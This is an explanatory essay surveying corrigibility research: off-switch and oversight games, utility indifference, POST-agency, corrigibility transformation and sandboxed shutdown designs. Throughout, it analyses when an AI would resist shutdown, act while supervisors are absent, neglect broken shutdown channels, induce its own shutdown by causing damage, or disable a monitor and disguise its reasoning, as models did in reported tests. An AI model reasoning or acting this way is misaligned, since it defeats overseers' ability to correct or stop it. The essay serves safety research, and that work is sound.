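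Even a cooperative AI would have difficulty if its owners lost their key, because it would have to decide whether the people asking for a new one were really its owners. Parity's library accepted the first user who asked to be its owner. An AI that did the same would be easy to steal, while one that accepted only the old key would keep its owners locked out. Its developers could reduce the problem by agreeing on a recovery procedure in advance, such as requiring several institutions to approve a new key together. A superintelligence might judge evidence of identity better than existing software, but it might also face impostors using similar AI.

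The comparison is weakest on motives, since none of these machines had goals. Galaxy 15 did not change course to avoid its operators, and it did not learn to resist from the thousands of commands that failed. Its timer could be trusted in 2022 because nothing aboard had any reason to reset it. A capable system with its own goal might reset a timer it could reach. It might also leave a broken channel unrepaired, even if it had not caused the fault, because a correction could interfere with its goal. An accident could therefore turn into resistance without any visible change, since a machine that cannot receive commands and one that ignores them can look the same from outside. Viking's engineers spent four months trying one explanation after another, and the delay did no harm. If a silent system were using that time to secure its own power, its operators could lose their last chance to stop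 it by waiting as long.

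## Two game models of when a machine should defer to people

None of the machines in the previous section had a goal that a correction could frustrate. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to study machines that have such goals. In the off-switch game, a robot decides once whether to let a person judge its plan. In the oversight game, the machine makes that decision over many steps, and the person may not be looking. In both models, a machine can have its own reason to accept human judgement, but that reason depends on what the machine believes about people and on whether they answer.

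### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that serves one human. It aims to maximise her utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is for her, but it doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot is considering an action whose utility to her is *U*, and it has three choices. It can act at once without giving her a say, for instance by disabling its off switch, which is worth *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her either to allow it, which is worth *U*, or to switch the robot off, which is worth 0.

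A human who judges perfectly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. By waiting, the robot keeps all the good outcomes and exchanges the bad ones for 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

min{ P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] }

where P is a probability and E an average, both according to the robot's beliefs. The first term is the gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the loss it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never the worse choice. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

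The robot waits because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good, and free information never lowers the expected result of a decision for an agent that maximises expected utility. It does not need to value obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which could switch the robot off whether or not the action was good. The robot would learn nothing from that and would do better to prevent it.

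Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she stops the action whenever it would be worth −20. The robot therefore gains 6 by deferring instead of acting at once, even though it already thought the action was probably good.

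Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with chance *e*, deferring yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This exceeds 1 only while *e* is below about 0.46. A human who decides by tossing a coin gives the robot 0.5, so it should ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning is more worrying if a superintelligence rates adults' judgement as poorly as the car rates the toddler's.

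A constant error rate is also too simple, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a worse judge. With β set to 10, she would allow the good action in the example about 73% of the time and the bad one about 12% of the time, so deferring would yield about 4.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

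### When nobody answers

The original game assumes the human is present. Suppose instead that she is absent with probability *q*, she judges perfectly when present, and the robot must treat silence as an order to switch off. Deferring then yields 7(1 − *q*), so acting at once is better when *q* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. If she also errs a fifth of the time when present, the threshold falls to about 77%.

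These limits are less generous than they look, because *q* is the robot's estimate, at the moment it chooses, of the chance that its supervisor is absent. If the robot can tell that she has gone to sleep, *q* is 1, so deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth 1. A robot with a good reason to defer all day therefore has a reason to act unasked at night, solely because she is no longer overseeing it. Its goal and its opinion of her judgement haven't changed.

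The outcome depends heavily on what silence means. If silence counts as permission, deferring yields 7(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 7 − 6*q*, which is never worse than acting at once. The robot then has no reason to avoid asking, but an absent human can't stop it. If the robot can instead pause until she returns, and the delay reduces the payoff by *c*, deferring yields 7 − *c* and is better than acting as long as *c* is less than 6. Pausing seems the best rule for work that can wait. It doesn't help with a spreading fire, and a machine with a strong incentive to act may classify many things as urgent. A command-loss timer like Galaxy 15's treats silence as an order to stop, so it would give a robot like this one a reason to act before the timer expired.

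*Human Control* (2023) proposes a standard better suited to lapses in human vigilance. The machine should shut down whenever a vigilant human would have asked it to, even if the actual human was not vigilant. The paper proves that a machine which learns and serves a person's preferences meets this standard if four conditions hold. Two of them are hard to guarantee outside a model. The machine must know what the human has observed, and the human must never request shutdown when it isn't needed.

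Asking may also take up her time, even when she answers at once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to three assumptions behind the off-switch result can produce machines that don't defer. The assumptions are that the game happens only once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, similarly found that the cost of messages affects the best strategy. In the example, asking is worth up to 6 to the robot, and would be worth much less if the robot were surer of the answer.

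### What happens as the robot learns

The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. The table keeps the same two outcomes, +10 and −20, and changes only the probability that the robot gives to the good one. The last two columns treat human error and human absence separately, and silence again means the robot is switched off.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge who is present | Acting wins if her error rate exceeds | Acting wins if her chance of absence exceeds |
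|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% | 86% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | 22% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure has almost nothing to learn by asking, so it would not wait for a supervisor who misses one request in twenty. A completely certain robot gains nothing by asking, so any chance that the supervisor is wrong or absent makes acting the better choice. Designers cannot solve this simply by keeping the robot ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

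This is the starting point of a dispute about "fully updated deference", the question of why a machine would still defer once it had learned everything it could about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, argue that the robot has a better option than the three in the game. It can refuse to be shut down, keep studying people, and act once it has learned enough. If it foresees that it will eventually stop needing human answers, it has a reason to protect itself now.

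In the worked example, suppose the robot disables its switch and works out for itself, with no reduction in payoff, whether the human would want the action. If it is wrong with probability *r*, the expected payoff is 7 − 13*r*, which is higher than the payoff from deferring whenever *r* is smaller than the human's error rate *e*. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledged that other sources might give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

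*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this point between Yudkowsky and Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless the robot is certain that observing is harmless, it should announce that action too and let people stop it. He also argued that a robot becomes certain of a badly wrong goal only if its designers ruled out the right one from the start, and that if they left in a goal that was nearly the same, people would still get almost everything they wanted.

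Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning long before it is certain. Once it expects to lose more than it gains by gathering more evidence, it acts on its best estimate. He thinks every rule anyone now knows how to write for learning human values would lead to an estimate far from the real values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that never needed correcting, which is different from a machine that people can correct.

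Russell and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether the machine's model of human wishes can end up wrong in a way nobody can correct. If that can't happen, the machine does little harm by refusing to shut down, because it refuses only when shutdown would be bad for people. But a machine stuck with a wrong model isn't made safe by its uncertainty, and that is when people most need the off switch. Yudkowsky has the stronger case on this narrow question, because people need an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong. Russell's argument is still a good reason to prefer an uncertain machine while it has much to learn.

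*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning. The theorem about free information holds for agents that maximise expected utility, but some other ways of deciding under risk allow an agent to refuse free information. Neth argues that even an AI that values learning may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

*The Veto Variable* describes the opposite extreme, an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being overruled. To this agent, people's power to intervene is a drawback even if the goal is human welfare. It could make intervention less likely without hurting anyone, for example by becoming so indispensable that people keep the switch but never use it. However, an agent that is sure of its goal but doubts its own competence might value an override as a way to catch its mistakes, so uncertainty about human wishes is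 not the only possible reason to defer.

It is also unclear how to build the robot in the game. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to train today's models to be uncertain about a hidden human goal. Russell accepts this for systems that rely entirely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but points out that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

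### When the robot's model of people is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what a single programming error can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine helps a person while inferring her goals from her behaviour. Carey's example has a machine choose between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The gamble's value depends on a fact about the person's preferences that only she knows.

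There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain about the human's preferences and can still learn about them from her orders. But it values the gamble at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the gamble whatever it learns from her. The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of cases, which contributes -2.5 to the game's expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human does. An off switch does not help, because the faulty machine values shutdown at 0 and has no reason to obey the command.

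Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown command whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe option and shut the machine down if it takes the gamble. She gets 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the command takes effect. The faulty machine will then do so, and the expected value becomes negative again.

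Carey's example is consistent with the mathematics of the off-switch game, because the sign error breaks the game's assumption that the robot starts with correct beliefs about the human. People install a shutdown button in case their other precautions fail, so a button that works only when the machine's beliefs are sound may fail when it is needed. Carey argues that a machine kept safe by uncertainty would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is computationally intractable. Carey prefers a system that accepts shutdown as long as one small, verified part of it works. Others, including Nayebi in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, propose designs that do not rely on uncertainty about human wishes.

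### When the machine knows something people do not

Even a machine that makes no errors and has no conflicting goal may have a reason to act without permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The two still have the same payoff, and the human still reasons perfectly.

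In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

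| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she refuses, because running the code would lose 1 on average, and on version 2.0 she agrees, because it would gain 2. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

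The assistant has bypassed her for her own benefit. If it could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her, and she would run only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing the human doesn't already know. At the other extreme, a machine that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. A superintelligence with more sensors and a good model of its supervisor would be closer to that extreme.

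A machine can defer less often when the person has more information or when the machine can tell her more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, under the best plan the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which allowing the machine one additional message takes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. They also considered a person who infers nothing from the machine's decision to ask. More information can lead such a person to worse decisions, so even a helpful machine could have a reason to keep her less informed.

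These results assume free feedback and a single decision, so they show what can happen rather than how often it will. In practice, supervisors can't tell from outside whether a machine skips permission because it knows better or because it has a different goal. Requiring the assistant always to ask would lower the payoff by 0.75 per decision in the file example. That loss could be worth accepting, because supervisors could then treat every unauthorised action as a warning.

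### The oversight game

In the off-switch game, giving attention takes the human no effort, and she does it every time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes attention take effort and replaces the single decision with a long series. It adds a control layer to an already trained agent, which is left unchanged. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the control layer chooses either to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

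The human therefore cannot stop an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati left out an override to represent settings where forcing the agent to stop would be impractical or impossible. They wanted to know when the agent would voluntarily submit to oversight. Their model addresses what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which people trust a system too much or can't keep up with it, and no agent is deliberately working against them.

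Their main guarantee is that if the agent benefits from playing instead of asking at some point, the human does not lose by it. The proof requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, the long-run value that each player expects can be written as

*V*(agent) = Φ + *D*(agent)

*V*(human) = Φ + *D*(human)

Both players share the quantity Φ, called the potential. *D*(agent) depends only on what the human does, and *D*(human) only on what the agent does. When the agent switches from asking to playing, *D*(agent) stays the same, so any gain to the agent must come from a rise in Φ. The human receives the same rise. She could still lose through *D*(human), so the proof also assumes that this term does not fall when the agent asks less often. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It excludes a human who benefits from being asked, as Bainbridge's operators might,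 since they need practice to keep their skill.

Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward. The guarantee is then almost trivial, because whatever raises one player's score raises the other's by the same amount. Overman and Bayati's shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one each time the agent asks or the human oversees. If any combination of behaviour avoids unsafe actions, one that does so with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the penalty alone while staying safe. But somebody still has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation.

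Another result limits how much useful work is lost to oversight. If each correction sacrifices at most ε of the task's value, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much later results count. Overman and Bayati point out that this limit applies to shutdown only if switching off would be nearly the best choice for the task. The result is therefore much more useful for small corrections than for stopping a system.

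### Testing the oversight game

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a grid of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient paths, then placed lava across those paths in three places without retraining the agent. Left alone, the agent walked through all three. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so a correction was a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At first both players intervened about half the time, and about 15% of the agent's behaviour led to violations. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players eventually intervened 28.2% of the time.

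The second test used 144 scenarios in which an agent has to follow vague instructions using tools such as email or a payment service. In one, a user wants to give guests access to a smart lock, and the agent has to find out who the guests are and how long they should have access. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion weights, one to play the agent and the other to play the human overseer. On 30 scenarios held out of training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and the overseer looked at 99.8% of them. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

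The two models learned to coordinate very well without exchanging messages about their plans. But the test gives little evidence about human supervisors, because the "human" was a language model trained alongside the agent on the same reward. It did not get bored, go off duty or lose its skill, as people can. The scenarios also had a clear division between risky and safe points, which most real work lacks.

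### Where the guarantee stops

If the two players' goals differ, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose each player's reward contains a private part worth at most κ per step. Overman and Bayati prove that when the agent benefits from choosing to play, that choice can make the human lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ). With a γ of 0.99, that is 400κ, so a private part worth 0.1 per step could make her lose as much as 40, compared with 50 for a step into the lava. The proof allows a loss that large, but the actual loss may be far smaller.

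Even when the human and the agent have identical rewards, the game has a bad stable outcome in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees. Overseeing achieves nothing if the agent never asks, and asking achieves nothing if the human never oversees. Either one reduces the reward by 0.1, so neither player has a reason to start alone, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. Learning in this kind of game leads to a stable outcome, but not necessarily a safe one. In the grid test, both players began by intervening often, which gave each a chance to discover that oversight worked. A workplace might instead start with an agent that seldom asks and a supervisor who has stopped looking. Somebody would then have to restore both habits at once, for example by requiring the agent to ask at certain steps and paying a person to answer.

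The model also assumes that every action passes through the control layer, which is reasonable for an agent that can act only through an operator's software. But an agent that found another route, such as a second account or an unmonitored program, could act without choosing between playing and asking, and the proof would not apply to those actions.

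## Designs for an AI that lets itself be shut down

The robot in the off-switch game defers to people only while it can still learn something from their answers. Other researchers have looked for designs in which an AI accepts shutdown whatever it believes about its supervisors. Such a design has to remove the AI's reason to resist shutdown without giving it a reason to seek shutdown or making it useless. The off switch also has to keep working, which is harder to ensure if nobody has checked it for months.

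### The criteria of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four criteria for a corrigible AI:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems, so any AI it creates must be corrigible too.

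The third criterion would matter most after an accident like Viking's.

Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that never had an incentive to mislead its programmers. They rejected the obvious approach of giving the AI an ordinary goal and adding penalties for lying, blocking its shutdown button and so on, which they compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The AI would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover.

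"Corrigibility" simplifies the problem to a single shutdown button and looks for a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that meets five requirements. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent a press, have no reason to cause one, build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. None of these requires the AI to keep the button working, so an AI could meet all five and still leave a broken button unrepaired. Most later work has the same gap.

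### Utility indifference

The best-known early proposal is Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This gives little protection, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to prevent it.

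Soares and colleagues studied a version of this. The AI takes an action *a*, then sees whether someone has pressed the button. It scores the result with one of two functions: *U*(normal), which measures success at its ordinary work, and *U*(shutdown), which rewards stopping safely. Its total utility is

*U*(normal) if nobody presses the button

*U*(shutdown) + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

where the correction term is

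*f*(*a*) = E[*U*(normal) | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*(shutdown) | pressed, *a*]

E is the value the AI expects on average, given its action and whether the button is pressed. The correction term adds what the AI would have gained by continuing and subtracts what it expects to gain from shutdown. Continuing and shutting down are then worth the same to the AI on average.

Suppose continued work has a utility of 10 for the AI and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. The AI can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either action reduces its utility by 1. The table shows its expected utility when shutdown has a fixed value of 2, when it has a fixed value of 20, and when the correction term applies.

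| Action | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | With the correction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Make a press less likely | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Make a press more likely | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9 |

An AI will try to prevent shutdown if it values shutdown too little, and try to cause it if it values shutdown too much. If continued work is worth 10, giving shutdown a fixed value of 10 balances the two at first. But if a setback cut the value of continued work to 4, the AI would prefer shutdown. The correction term adjusts the value of shutdown as the AI's prospects change, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the shutdown button and would waste any effort it spent trying.

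Under the same arithmetic, the AI has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for cranes on a building site, and adding code that halts the cranes when the button is pressed lowers the value of continued work from 10 to 9.9. If the AI leaves the code out, a press leaves the cranes moving and *U*(shutdown) is −1,000 instead of 2. With the code, the correction term is 7.9, so a press is worth 2 + 7.9 = 9.9. Without it, the correction term is 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The AI therefore leaves out the code to gain 0.1, because the correction term fully offsets the disaster.

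Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI will not give up anything, however small, to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Until someone presses the button, it acts as if it were certain that nobody would. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but still makes the AI act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

Indifference can also give the AI a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose the AI receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. The AI could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI values continued work at 10, and the correction term makes a press worth 10 as well. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". An AI that can't reach its button might do something destructive after each bad outcome so that people would press it.

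The robot in the off-switch game might treat a supervisor's absence as an opportunity, but an indifferent AI would not, because its attitude to the button does not depend on whether anyone is nearby. The danger during a long lapse in supervision is that it would neglect the shutdown system. If it spent months writing software and building other agents, it would omit the shutdown function whenever that saved effort, and it would not repair a failed receiver. By the time people returned, the AI might still be willing to stop, but shutting it down might no longer stop much of what it had built.

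It is also unclear how much effort an AI should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI told to preserve this behaviour however much effort that takes might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Agents that ignore how long they will run

The table above shows that when an ordinary agent is balanced between the two outcomes, a slight improvement to either one makes it want to resist shutdown or to seek it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that the theorems behind this result assume complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, even a small improvement to one of them makes it prefer that one. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still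 have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, meaning the time until the shutdown signal arrives. The agent picks whichever of two ten-step runs better serves its goal, but it chooses at random between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, however good the longer one is. In practice, an agent can rarely choose a length outright and instead chooses actions that make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley proves that, under some conditions a competent agent would probably meet, an agent trained this way never makes a sacrifice to shift probability from one length to another.

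In Thornley's main example, the agent has turned out badly and cares only about paperclips. It can either allow shutdown, which will probably come after one step, or give up one paperclip so that it will probably run for a second step.

| Choice | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Chance of a second step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
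| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. It finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in either case, so it allows it. The agent knows that resistance would work, but acts as if it couldn't change when shutdown comes. The design therefore doesn't require anyone to give the agent the right goal first.

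Developers can train this disposition by lowering an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In tests on two small language models, this cut the average probability of paying to delay shutdown from 62% to 30% in one and from 42% to 23% in the other. These are large reductions for a method that only trains agents to choose randomly between lengths, but they fall far short of the proof, in which the agent never pays to delay shutdown.

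The proof also requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off in some way. Thornley argues that it almost always does, since time and computing power used to resist cannot also go into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that resists as a by-product of its work, for example by building its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Another is an agent that would take surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. If it then expected to make ten paperclips in the second step instead of two, resisting would no longer be worse for every length of time it might run, and the proof would not apply. Thornley recommends providing several separate ways to shut the agent down and making resistance use up a lot of its resources. That seems sensible, although a superintelligence running many large projects could obstruct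 several of the shutdown methods without trying to.

Thorstad objects that the design wastes useful work. In one grid world, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. A perfectly trained agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax. The agent does lose useful work when people would be happy for it to continue, but the same disposition stops it from prolonging its run when they want it to end.

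A long lapse in oversight exposes a different weakness, which Thornley calls recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is honest, it has a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100. If it steals, that chance falls to 1% because people will probably shut it down. Honest work yields about $100 on average and theft about $3, but theft earns $1 more for any given length of run, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. This works only if somebody notices the theft. The threat of shutdown does not deter such an agent, so it is safe only as long as its supervisors shut it down when it misbehaves.

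If the update channel breaks, the agent will not repair it. A repair would take effort and make an earlier shutdown more likely, and the agent will not spend effort to change when shutdown is likely to happen. Thornley sets aside the criterion that the agent should repair the channel. The definition of shutdown covers only the arrival of a particular signal, so that a robot can still take care to avoid traffic. If the signal cannot get through and people try to cut the power instead, the agent could treat the power cut as an accident and work to prevent it. Designers could include a loss of power in the definition, but they would have to think of this before training.

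### A goal rewritten to accept updates

Shutdown is only one form of correction, and developers more often want to change a system and keep it running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released in October 2025) gives a procedure for turning almost any goal into a version that leads an AI to accept updates.

The first step seems to make matters worse, because it lets the AI refuse any update at no cost. An AI that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on hiding its behaviour or sabotaging the channel. The second step removes the reason to refuse. The new goal scores each action by what it would achieve under the old goal if the AI refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them. A small bonus δ for accepting then breaks the tie:

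new score of an action = value of that action under the old goal if updates are refused + δ if the AI accepts updates

The AI receives this score when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later scores. It therefore gains nothing by protecting its future self.

Hudson illustrates the procedure with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. The agent passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. The values below are invented, with a bonus of 1.

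| Choice | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Disable requests first, then refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, then accept | 8 | 9 |

The AI now does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown if the request comes. Hudson proves that the AI performs just as well under the new goal until an update arrives, and that it will also let people interrupt an action partway through. The procedure also seems to avoid managing the news. In the coin example, an arm that presses the button after tails adds nothing to the score, because the score is calculated as if the AI would refuse the resulting shutdown and get nothing for tails, as before. Soares and colleagues had suggested that this kind of reasoning, about what would happen if the AI did something else,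 might solve the problem.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the instructions gave the ordinary goal and mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the new goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time. Hudson intended the new goal to make the models accept being caught, not to make them behave better. But a model that follows a written instruction to accept shutdown may not have the goal that the mathematics describes. Hudson expects the method to be more robust if it is applied in training.

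The procedure relies on every way of blocking updates taking the AI at least a little effort, because the AI has no reason to avoid one that takes none. Hudson therefore advises building the update system so that disrupting it always takes some effort. But a superintelligence might find ways of doing its work that happen to disrupt updates with no extra effort.

If oversight lapsed, the AI would remain just as willing to accept an update, since it receives the bonus whether or not one ever comes. But as Hudson notes, the AI may do great damage before anyone asks for a change. A broken update channel is more serious, because the score is calculated as if the AI will refuse every update. The AI therefore gains nothing from a working channel and has no reason to repair a broken one.

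The AI also accepts updates only through channels that its developers designated in advance. This keeps strangers from reprogramming it. In one of Hudson's experiments, the correct behaviour is to disable a shutdown signal from an undesignated source. If the official channel failed and the AI's owners tried another, they would look like such a source unless they had designated the second channel while the first still worked.

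Hudson extends the procedure to cover other agents that the AI builds, penalising it for creating any that are not corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that would create such an agent. Compiling that list would be hard even for today's systems, which routinely write and launch other programs.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea that several philosophers and computer scientists had already explored. The AI does useful work as its second choice, while it cannot reach the off switch. If it turns out to be more capable than its developers expected, it will reach the switch and shut itself down.

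Conitzer proposes placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple shutdown button just outside it. The developers design the inner sandbox so that any worrying ability gives the AI a quick way out. For example, if they worry that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the web, they set up a public page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they add puzzles about human thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person.

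Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, but reports no experiment. The proof depends on four assumptions. First, for every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. Third, that AI escapes and presses the button immediately. Fourth, the developers then stop building stronger AIs.

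The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because people would have to foresee every dangerous ability and design an exit for each. Conitzer suggests that, with luck, an AI might develop an ability they had foreseen before one they had missed. The last assumption is doubtful because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the AI can no longer get out before it becomes dangerous.

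An AI that wants to be shut down may also choose a harmful way to achieve this. Soares and colleagues warn that if it cannot press the shutdown button itself, it might do damage on purpose to make people press it. Conitzer adds that it might make major changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds, or create other AIs to check that it has. The goal therefore has to specify a quick shutdown with few side effects, and nobody yet knows how to state that precisely.

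Conitzer's design depends less on people paying attention than the others do, because the AI shuts itself down without waiting for anyone to notice that it has become dangerous. But a watchdog timer or similar software could restart the AI before anyone learned why it had stopped. Conitzer also describes how an AI might work well for years and solve one of the puzzles only after the world has come to rely on it.

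The AI would also have a reason to repair a broken shutdown button. It would not have the same reason to repair the channel for updates, and it might resist an update that strengthened the inner sandbox, because that would make the button harder to reach. The design could help stop an AI that had become too capable, but it would do little to help correct one.

### Narrowing the problem to catastrophes

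Thorstad thinks researchers have accepted solutions with serious drawbacks without showing that the problem is as hard as they suppose. Thorstad's shutdown requirements apply only when an AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The AI should then shut down when asked and should not try to prevent the request. In other circumstances, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad allows the AI to encourage people to shut it down, which the 2015 requirements forbid.

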